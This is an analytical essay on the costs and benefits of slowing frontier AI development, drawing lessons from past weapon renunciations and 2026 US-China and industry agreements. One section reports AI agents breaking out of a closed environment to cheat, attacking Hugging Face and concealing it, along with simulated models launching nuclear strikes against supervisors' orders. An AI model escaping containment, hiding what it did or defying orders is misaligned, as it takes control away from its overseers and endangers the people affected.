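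AI's effect on military results in general is less certain. The Pentagon's plan for linking its forces, which Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, relies on AI to interpret incoming information and speed up commanders' decisions, and it also covers nuclear command and control. Yet in 2025 Congress's auditors were still recommending that the Pentagon develop a way to measure the plan's progress. Dasdan uses the war in Ukraine to show how competition can override talk of restraint, since both sides rapidly increased their production and use of drones despite international discussions on limits. This is good evidence about drones but weaker evidence about frontier models, because many drones use little AI.

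### Economic value

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by August 2026. They attribute the growth to coding and agentic tasks. Scientists use the same kind of model. Bogaart and colleagues found that biologists now acknowledge using language models, for jobs such as reviewing literature and writing code, almost as often as they acknowledge using AI tools designed for biology.

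Investors expect much more. In September 2026 Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly raising money at about $1.4 trillion, as Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Spending on data centres and other AI capital could reach 2.5% of American GDP in 2027, according to a forecast cited in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*.

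Revenue comes from existing models, which a state keeps if it pauses development. Valuations depend on the progress investors expect, so a pause could lower them even if no customer left. AI shares fell in the week after several company heads called in September for a slowdown.

A high valuation also doesn't show how much a country gains from AI. Cloutier and colleagues describe a fear among investors that cheap open-weight models will turn AI into a commodity with thin profits. If that happened, AI companies would be worth less, while the businesses that use their models might benefit more. Some of the expected gains may also take time to arrive. In an October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe a test of six AI models on 11 realistic tasks from Epoch's own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, and conclude that AI could not yet automate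 the institute.

### Why civilian use raises the price of restraint

Nixon could renounce biological weapons because nuclear weapons served the same purpose for the United States. AI has many uses, and no single substitute covers them all. An army without it would need more intelligence analysts, programmers and planners, and would still be slower at work where speed matters. Businesses, hospitals and laboratories would need substitutes for it too.

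Germ weapons and test explosions had almost no civilian customers. When testing stopped, the government could replace the nuclear laboratories' lost work with a programme that planners expected to cost $4–5 billion a year. Anthropic's annual revenue alone is several times that, even after adjusting for inflation, so a government could not easily compensate the AI industry for a long halt in the same way.

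Private ownership also makes AI harder for a government to slow. Fujimoto and Benz draw on an essay by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, who point out that governments led the development of nuclear weapons while private companies are driving AI. Nixon could end a programme by ordering his own army to stop it, but a government that slows AI imposes costs on companies, their investors and their customers, all of whom can object.

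The newest model, however, has a close substitute in the model before it. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best open-weight model in September scored three points below the leading closed model on a widely used index and cost 60% as much. A closed model is one that its developer keeps on its own computers. Many users could therefore switch to a slightly worse model without losing much. AI as a whole is highly valuable and has few substitutes, but having the next model two months sooner may be worth far less.

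### Slowing and giving up

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines "pacing" as moderating when AIs above a certain capability level are developed in a country or in the world. A country that paces its development still expects to have those AIs one day.

An invented example shows how much more a country would lose by giving up AI than by delaying it. Suppose AI brings a country benefits at a rate of 100 units a year, and progress raises that rate by 60 units each year. Over three years the benefits come to 570 units. A country that gave up AI would lose all of them. If it instead paused progress for two months and then continued at its old pace, its AI would stay two months behind where it would have been. After the pause, the rate of benefit would be 60 × 2/12 = 10 units a year lower, and the total loss over the three years would be about 29 units, or 5% of the benefits.

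The loss grows with the length of the pause. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a halt that could last for decades. People could keep using today's AI, but Scher and colleagues accept that the halt would forgo useful new capabilities, hurt industry and financial markets, and end the United States' lead. A pause that long comes close to giving up everything AI has yet to bring.

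Rivals matter as well. A state cares about its lead, the time a rival would need to reach the point where the state is now. Suppose a state leads by 6 months and pauses for 2. If the rival keeps its full pace, it moves 2 months closer and the lead falls to 4. But if half the rival's progress depends on copying the leader, and copying stops during the pause, the rival advances by only 1 month and the lead falls to 5. In general,

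new lead = old lead − length of pause × (1 − *c*),

where *c* is the share of the rival's progress that depends on copying.

The second case may be too favourable to the leader. A rival that is 6 months behind can keep studying what the leader has already released, so it may not slow down until it has nearly caught up. *c* could therefore be close to zero for a short pause, even if the rival has learned most of what it knows from others.

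A state could also use the pause to make copying harder by improving the security of its laboratories. If the rival then advanced by only 0.9 months for each month of the leader's progress, the leader would regain 0.1 months of lead every month. A lead that the pause had reduced to 4 months would return to 6 after 20 months. Anthropic gave security as one of its main reasons for delaying the training of its next model in late 2026.

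### Estimates of the lead

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag by finding the first day a publicly available closed model matched its score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337, which the leading closed models had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

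The gap is wider on cyber tasks. In October, Barry compared GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models and estimated the gap at 6–7 months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated 4–7 months in July, down from 6–10 months through most of 2025 (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

People who propose slowing AI give estimates in a similar range. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

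| Estimate | Comparison | Gap | Gap after a two-month pause, if the rival keeps its full pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best Chinese open-weight model, general ability | 93 days | 32 days |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight models, length of tasks | 4.4 months | 2.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Best open-weight model, cyber | 6–7 months | 4–5 months |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Chinese models in general | At most 6–12 months, usually | At most 4–10 months |

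The last column, calculated by subtraction, shows that the same pause could erase two thirds of the United States' lead or only a sixth of it, depending on the estimate.

None of these figures measures one government's lead over another. Open-weight models come from several countries, and Chinese companies may have better models that are unreleased. The leading American companies also hold back models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Raschka's measure of the gap also changes a good deal when nobody pauses. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its developer released the weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind a month later because there had been no new release.

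The US lead in computing power is much larger. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. A pause in development does not remove the chips, so the country with more of them might recover a lost lead faster than its rival could extend a new one. But this advantage may not last through a long pause, because new capacity is doubling every nine months and China could build more of its own.

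### When two months matter

A lead of a few months is worth more when models improve quickly. Mozilla measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, which in its data doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. Open-weight models trail by 4.4 months, so closed models can complete tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long. If closed models stopped improving for two months while open-weight models kept up that pace, the ratio would fall to 1.35.

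METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, put the current doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026). At that speed, a 4.4-month lead means the leader's models can do tasks 2.33 times as long. The same pause would reduce that ratio to 1.59, so the leader would lose more of its advantage when progress is faster.

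Progress could speed up if AI does more of the research that produces better AI. The state with the best model would then improve its models fastest, and its lead would grow. If it paused just before this process took off, a rival might speed up first. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. This suggests that the process has begun, but progress at a steady rate twice as fast as before is still far from runaway growth in which two months could be decisive.

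A short lead could also matter if it let a state do something decisive before its rival could respond, such as disabling the rival's nuclear forces. But a rival that feared this would have reason to act first. Fujimoto and Benz describe a proposed form of deterrence in which states sabotage any project that threatens to give one country dominance over AI. If rivals would do this, a larger lead brings more danger as well as more power, and a leader that slows down may become safer.

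In cyber defence, the lead gives a country time to prepare. The AI Security Institute regards the gap between closed and open models as advance notice of when anyone will be able to download the abilities that only a few companies have now. A country that leads by six months has six months to find and fix its weak points. If it paused for two months while its rivals kept going, it would lose a third of that time, unless its defenders got more done with the models they already had.

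Two months matter much less when users are slow to adopt existing models. If an army needs two years to train its staff and connect a model to its weapons, a rival with a slightly better model but slower procurement gains little. They also matter little for tasks that current models already do well enough. A model that can translate an intercepted message accurately is about as useful for that task as its successor.

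### What a company's delay postpones

Anthropic has come closest to a real test of a pause by deciding to delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the effect using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. The median estimate was that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland and his colleagues think this is slightly too low.

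The effect is so small because Anthropic did not stop its research. Its staff can keep improving their methods with existing models and use the results in the next model when training begins. The company loses some time on one large project but keeps most of its progress.

Waiting to use each new model for research would have a larger effect, because it would slow every later generation:

| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
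|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months later | About 3.5–5 months later |

These are Lifland's medians, and he stresses that they are very uncertain. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the same project's model separately in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. They explain that researchers would keep working with the last model they were allowed to use, which would be only slightly worse than the new one.

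These estimates depend on one family of models of a process that nobody has yet seen in full. The delay in pretraining was also a company's decision, which sets its country back less than a national pause would. OpenAI and Google could continue while Anthropic waited, so the American lead over China may not have changed. Anthropic itself may have lost more. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are seldom more than a few months apart.

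A small delay also brings small benefits. If a pause postpones dangerous AI by three days, a state loses little, but safety researchers gain only three days. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. An advocate of slowing AI therefore cannot combine the small loss from a short pause with the safety gained from a long one. In the decision rule, both the loss and the gains grow with the length of the pause, and the case for restraint depends on which grows faster.

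### AI that its owner cannot control

All of this assumes that more capable AI is good for the state that has it. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that beyond a certain point it is not. Developers build a modern AI with an automated process that adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well. Nobody can read the system's goals from those numbers or set the goals directly. Current models lie to users and cheat on tasks despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. If developers built a superintelligence in the same way, it could pursue goals they never intended, and nobody would be strong enough to correct it. Scher and his colleagues think the likely result is human extinction, which would include the people of the country that built it.

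On this view, superintelligence resembles the sawback bayonet, which Germany withdrew because it endangered the soldiers who carried it. A state should give up a weapon that harms it more than it helps, even if it gets nothing in return.

Some evidence suggests that control is already a problem. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations describes an incident in the summer of 2026 in which OpenAI lost control of a group of AI agents. The agents broke out of a closed environment to cheat on their tasks, attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and concealed what they had done. Fujimoto and Benz cite two sets of simulated crises in which models acted as military or political decision-makers. In the first, all five models tested tended to escalate, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. In the second, some of the 12 newer models tested launched nuclear strikes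 against their supervisors' orders. Simulations may exaggerate what models would do in real use, and the agents' attack did not come close to threatening a government's survival. But the incident and the simulations both show that a model can act against its owner's instructions.

Martin goes further and says that if models become more capable than the people who train them, "by definition we have lost our ability to impose our will on them." That does not follow, since patients can direct a surgeon who knows far more than they do. Whether people could direct a superintelligence depends on its goals and on the tools they have for checking its work. Amodei believes developers can build such AI safely, and writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

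The size of the risk matters a great deal. Suppose, in another invented example, that superintelligence is worth 100 units to a state that controls it, but does 1,000 units of harm to every country if its builder loses control. With a 10% chance of losing control, the expected value of building it is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10, so a state that could be sure nobody else would build it should hold back.

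But suppose a rival would build it with the same risk, and the state would lose 50 units if the rival kept control. Holding back would then be worth −0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −145, much worse than the −10 from building. The state should hold back only if it thinks the rival is less than about 7% likely to go ahead. If the risk of losing control is 50%, building is worth −450 and letting the rival build is worth −525. The state should then hold back unless the rival is more than about 86% likely to go ahead.

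So an AI can have negative value to its owner and still be worth building because its owner fears a rival. People who put the risk near 10% and people who put it far higher can accept this reasoning and still give a government opposite advice.

Governments do not now appear to see advanced AI as more of a danger to its owner than an asset. According to Basu, President Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy, and in September 2026 he vowed not to "stifle" the technology. Days later he turned down calls to work with China on AI safety, as The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported. Hegseth's strategy and China's procurement requests suggest the same. Investors also seem willing to accept the risk, since the Anthropic prospectus that projected the company's valuation also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to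 humanity."

This reply is strong as a prediction, because governments act on what they believe AI is worth, but it doesn't show that their beliefs are correct. A government that overestimated its ability to control AI would race for something that harmed it.

Governments have also begun to take the danger somewhat more seriously. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), and Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents. The same month, six American companies signed a White House accord that calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. The accord is voluntary and does not slow anyone down, but its safeguards suggest that the government sees some risk from more powerful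 AI to the country that builds it.

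## Which lessons carry over to slowing AI

People who want to slow frontier AI draw several lessons from the weapons that states have given up. The selection effect distorts any estimate of how much a state loses through restraint, but it does less damage to lessons about how a government managed to stop or how it coped afterwards.

### "Restraint was cheap"

The American renunciation of biological weapons doesn't show that a state would lose little by slowing AI. The United States lost little by giving them up, but we would expect that of a weapon a government chose to renounce, however much a state would lose by slowing AI. Adding persistent mines and anti-satellite tests doesn't strengthen the inference, because governments could spare those too.

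When a government renounces a weapon, it shows that it expected to gain more than it would lose. But we could draw that conclusion about AI only after a government had slowed down, so it doesn't help us predict whether one will.

The reversals are a better guide. American governments deferred the neutron bomb, restricted mines and promised to retire unreliable cluster munitions while the armed forces still wanted those weapons. In each case the government or its successor changed course within three to nine years. Frontier AI is worth far more than any of these weapons, so a long halt would probably face more pressure to end. A delay of a few months might be over before that pressure built up.

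### "Rivals will follow"

The Soviet Union secretly expanded its germ weapons programme after Nixon renounced the American one. A sceptic can argue that if Moscow did not reciprocate over a weapon that Washington thought marginal, a rival is even less likely to do so over AI, which Washington values highly, because the rival has more to gain by pressing ahead.

The argument assumes that germ weapons were worth as little to Moscow as to Washington. But a rival decides based on how much it values a weapon and what it fears, and Soviet leaders may have had reasons for wanting germ weapons that American officials did not share.

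Suppose a rival would gain 20 units by continuing to develop AI while the leader pauses, but would lose 1,000 units in a disaster. If the rival thinks continuing adds 1 percentage point to the risk of disaster, the expected harm is 10 units and it continues. If it thinks the added risk is 3 points, the expected harm is 30 units and it pauses too. The rival's decision doesn't depend on how much the leader values AI.

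The American and Chinese governments do seem to value AI about equally, though. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" and a Chinese five-year plan's call to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. These statements support the sceptic's conclusion better than the Soviet case does.

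Lonergan writes that Chinese leaders also see AI as a risk, both to the Communist Party's security and to international stability. James Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, argues that an AI agreement would require both a shared sense of danger and a shared view that governments must act on it. He thinks China is worried about AI as a weapon but seems to believe it can manage the risk without pausing. In the example above, China would be the rival that puts the added risk at 1 point.

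A rival may also distrust the offer itself, as Soviet germ scientists did when they took Nixon's renunciation for a hoax. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an American columnist recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing that the superpowers had built up nuclear cooperation slowly, and the counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators described Washington's request for AI talks as a sign that it feared China was pulling ahead. They might read an American slowdown the same way.

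Rivals sometimes follow when a state gives up weapons. Gorbachev answered Bush's withdrawal of tactical nuclear weapons within eight days, when both governments had reason to worry about who would control Soviet warheads. This is a more encouraging precedent for AI than the germ weapons case, but it would apply only if Chinese leaders came to fear uncontrolled AI at least as much as they fear falling behind.

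### "Leaders can overrule their armed forces"

American politicians stopped nuclear testing over the objections of the weapons laboratories and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. This is some evidence that politicians could overrule similar objections to slowing AI. But informed people disagreed about the value of further tests, so Clinton could find some who supported him. A president who wanted to slow AI against the united advice of the armed forces would have no such support.

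In 1993 the laboratories wanted to continue and the president stopped them, whereas in 2026 the heads of AI companies are asking for limits that the White House has not imposed. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all pleaded for strict limits on the same day. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), the White House adviser David Sacks dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself.

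A company that slows down alone may lose customers to its competitors, whereas a law would bind them all. The companies are therefore asking for something closer to a treaty than to a unilateral renunciation, and their requests don't show that they could easily spare faster progress.

Even a president who favors restraint may not be able to make it last. American policy on mines changed with the party in the White House, while the halt in nuclear testing began as an act of Congress and has continued under every president since.

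### "A substitute can come after the halt"

The United States stopped nuclear testing before it had built most of the simulations that replaced the tests, so a government doesn't always need a substitute ready before it stops. The selection effect doesn't change that conclusion. But it is risky to count on a substitute arriving. The Pentagon postponed its ban on less reliable cluster munitions when the safer ones came late.

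Three kinds of AI could serve as substitutes for the next frontier model:

| Candidate | What it could replace | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Today's frontier models, with better tools and better-trained users | Much of what a new model would add in its first months | Falls further behind if rivals keep improving theirs |
| Narrow systems, each built for one job, such as steering a drone or predicting a protein's shape | Particular military and scientific uses | No one system covers the range of work that a general model does |
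| More capable general systems that developers can reliably control | Nearly everything | Nobody has shown how to build them at superhuman levels of ability |

A controllable general system would be the most valuable substitute, and developing one is the main purpose of many proposed slowdowns. People disagree about how long that would take. Lifland doubts that researchers, even with help from AI, will know with high confidence how to make superintelligent AI safe within a year or two. Amodei thinks the right choices could make the risks very small, and seems to expect this to take less time than Lifland does.

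Nuclear weapons scientists also had an easier task in one respect. They needed to know whether warheads of a known design still worked, and that question stayed the same from year to year. A substitute for frontier AI has to keep up with what rivals can do. If China slowed down too, today's models might be good enough for much longer. The lesson therefore supports a mutual slowdown more than one by the United States alone.

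### "A leader gains by not pioneering an equaliser"

Meselson did not want the United States to introduce a cheap strategic weapon that weaker states could copy. Frontier AI is very expensive to develop, but others can then copy some of its abilities for much less. One method is distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. In July 2026, Anthropic complained that Chinese companies were closing the gap this way without permission, and it called for tighter export controls (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

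Whether the leader gains by waiting depends on how much its rivals rely on copying it. Suppose the leader could develop a new ability now, and followers could copy it 8 months later but would need 30 months to develop it themselves. If the leader waits 12 months, the followers get the ability in month 20 instead of month 8. But a rival that could develop it alone in 10 months would be delayed by only two months, and would overtake the leader.

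Small states and terrorist groups resemble the followers in this example, and China is closer to the capable rival. In October 2026, Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, put the American lead over China at about six months (The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026)). China gets some of its speed from copying, but it also has strong laboratories of its own.

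The lesson therefore applies best to abilities that would help weak actors and that a leading state can keep to itself. Chris McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, thinks the United States and China would both benefit if nobody released models that could help terrorists make biological weapons. (James Lewis points out that even well-designed biological weapons would still be hard to use.) A state could withhold such a model from the public and still use it for its own research, so it would lose much less than by slowing all frontier development.

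### Narrow uses and the blinding-laser ban

States have already agreed to give up one narrow use of a valuable technology. In 1995 they adopted a protocol that forbids using or transferring laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, but armies may still use lasers to measure distances and guide weapons.

In the Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026), the lawyer Natalie Nunn credits the success of the ban on blinding lasers to its timing and clear wording. States acted before the lasers became common in battle, and they banned a specific design feature instead of a whole technology. States banned landmines after armies had built them into their plans, and several European states have since left that ban.

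Low military value could explain the same contrast. Armies had many other ways to disable a soldier, and the ban still allowed the uses of lasers they needed most. Nunn does not assess the military value of blinding lasers, so her comparison cannot show whether early action or low value mattered more.

The difference matters for her own proposal to ban weapons that select and attack people without meaningful human control. An army whose enemy jams its drones has a strong reason to want drones that can finish an attack without a pilot. If blinding lasers were easy to ban because armies could spare them, autonomous weapons will be much harder to ban, even if governments act early and define them clearly.

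AI in nuclear command is closer to the laser case. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a runner-up in an annual essay contest, treats the agreement as a starting point for wider cooperation. McGuire disagrees. He calls nuclear command "likely a class of one" because he doesn't think both countries would willingly keep AI out of any other military capability.

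The decision rule supports McGuire's doubts. A state might save a few minutes by letting a machine decide. Those minutes are worth little if enough of its weapons would survive a first strike for it to retaliate later, and a mistake could start a nuclear war. Such a state therefore gains much and loses little by giving up this use. The agreement doesn't show that either government would give up a use of AI that it values. It also leaves open the role of AI elsewhere in military decision-making, where Lonergan sees new risks to stability.

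Bans on particular uses of AI are different from slowing frontier AI. A government could keep humans in charge of its nuclear weapons and ban autonomous killing while still training more powerful general models as fast as it can. Such bans may be worth having, but they wouldn't stop a developer from losing control of a general model, and they are weak evidence that states will accept limits on frontier AI.

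Advocates of early action want governments to influence AI more broadly. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026), an article in *Arms Control Today*, presents an initiative whose organisers want governments, companies and experts to shape AI together "before today's choices become tomorrow's constraints". There is still time to do this for some uses, but American forces already rely on frontier models in combat, so the opportunity may be closing for general AI.

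### What the September agreements cover

The United States made two agreements on AI in late September 2026, one with China and one with American companies, but neither requires anyone to slow down.

The White House announced the agreement with China on 25 September, after Xi's visit to Washington. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet alongside the Chinese government's statement, and the two match closely. The two countries would hold a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting due in November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The main difference is that the American text uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese text has "AI".

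Lonergan compares this to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, voluntary steps that made rivals less secretive and so reduced the risk of accidental escalation. She does not regard it as arms control, because it doesn't limit either country's development of AI and includes no way to verify or enforce it.

The channel was incomplete even as a warning system. Berkowitz reported in September that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep them under human oversight (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A week later the talks had not taken place, and neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks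 Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

Before the summit, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged both governments to discuss slowing frontier AI development, but the published terms do not mention a slowdown.

Six American companies signed the other agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September. It covers internal safety controls and audits, and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, objects that it leaves autonomous weapons unregulated and places no legal obligation on the companies.

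Both agreements fit the idea that states start with what they can spare. A hotline costs little and doesn't reduce either country's power. But the Cold War hotline also came first. McGuire notes that the United States and the Soviet Union signed the hotline agreement and a treaty limiting nuclear tests within nine months of the Cuban Missile Crisis. He thinks the crisis made both governments take the danger seriously, and that China's leaders have had no comparable experience.

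### A waiting period and its critics

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on safety could keep up. In November, Amodei set out principles for an American law. Under one of them, a company that developed a frontier model with significantly greater abilities would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could make the wait much longer.

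The wait is meant to prevent what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds its successor and humans neither take part in the process nor understand it. He still rejects a pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

If Congress imposed the wait regardless of what China did, the restraint would be unilateral. But Amodei also wants to keep export controls, which would slow China and so protect part of the American lead. Nixon had no comparable way to hold back the Soviet germ programme.

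Amodei also expects companies to copy one another's good practices, because recruits and customers prefer careful companies. He points out that Anthropic promised on its own to give outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, and that the White House accord later recommended similar steps for the industry. This is a modest success for unilateral example. But evaluators do little to slow a company down, so this case doesn't show that competitors would copy a delay that put them at a disadvantage.

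Lifland welcomes the waiting period but wants it longer. He would also limit the computing power companies may use for AI research. His larger disagreement is about China. He thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead.

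In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026) questions the value of the lead that Amodei wants to protect. He agrees that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but he asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. He also asks why we should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of these.

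A good argument against treating a small lead in AI as decisive is that the lead either is one advantage among many, so a state can do without some of it, or comes from AI so powerful that its owner may lose control of it. But a model between these extremes could be good enough at cyberattacks to give a country a serious advantage for some months and still do what its owner wants. How much a short wait would set a country back depends largely on how likely such a model is.

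### Bargaining from a longer lead

Others propose that the United States get further ahead before it offers to slow down. McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, wrote before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 that China was eight months behind. He thinks much tighter export controls could extend the American lead to 18 or 24 months. China would then be more willing to negotiate, he argues, because even a modest limit on American AI would help it. It would also be more likely to keep its promises, for fear that a stronger United States would catch it cheating.

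Mahmood attributes a similar goal to unnamed American policymakers, who he says want a lead of up to two years before they negotiate. McGuire gives the same figure but wrote as a think tank expert, and neither account shows that the goal is official policy.

Mahmood doubts that an unequal deal would work. He argues that past agreements on strategic arms either set limits between equals or came after the weaker side had decided it could not win. Under the unequal battleship limits of 1922, Japan accepted three fifths of the tonnage allowed to the United States or Britain, but it came to resent the terms and withdrew in the 1930s.

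In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that China will not accept a deal that puts it permanently in second place, as a mutual promise to slow down would if it froze the American lead. They want the United States to threaten to throttle China's progress, then drop that threat in exchange for a mutual slowdown.

Both plans use pressure, but they treat the American lead differently. McGuire wants to make the lead larger and keep most of it. Salib thinks China would have little reason to sign an agreement that simply preserved the lead. Pressure could also backfire. Chinese commentators cited in Asia Times expect further American controls to push China towards self-sufficiency, which would weaken the threat both plans depend on.

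Lifland would pause first and then bargain, whereas McGuire would bargain only from a longer lead. The nuclear record does not show which order is better. Gorbachev's first halt in nuclear testing won no American response, but his second came when members of Congress were ready to use it to press for an American halt. An American pause in AI would be more likely to work if some Chinese officials already wanted a slowdown and could use the pause to press for a Chinese one.

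### How much use the precedents are

The strongest case against using the precedents challenges their lessons about how states can hold back, as well as about what states will give up. Clinton could overrule his advisers because experts disagreed about the value of further nuclear tests. Simulations could replace the tests because the United States only wanted to maintain the warheads it had. Without those conditions, these methods might have failed.

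AI also has much in common with the cases in which governments reversed a renunciation. The armed forces, companies and investors all want it, no full substitute exists, and a rival is close behind. Judging from this record, a long unilateral halt in AI would probably either never start or not last.

The best argument for the precedents accepts that forecast but applies it only to long halts. A state that waits two or three months loses much less than one that gives up AI. Restraint could also bring larger gains than in any earlier case, because an AI might escape and destroy the country that built it, which nobody expected of the American germ arsenal. If a government decides to slow down, the precedents offer methods that have worked before. The halt in nuclear testing made an exception if another state tested, and it came with orders to stay ready to resume and a yearly review by the laboratory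 directors. These safeguards reduce the harm if the decision turns out to be wrong, so they are even more useful when the technology is valuable.

The precedents are therefore more useful for designing a short, reversible delay than for predicting whether a government will choose one. Congress could use a nuclear explosion as the trigger for lifting its ban because seismometers can often detect one. No instrument would detect that a Chinese laboratory had begun using a new model to build the next. An AI law would need a different trigger, such as the release of a Chinese model that outperforms the best American one, and by then the United States would already have lost its lead.
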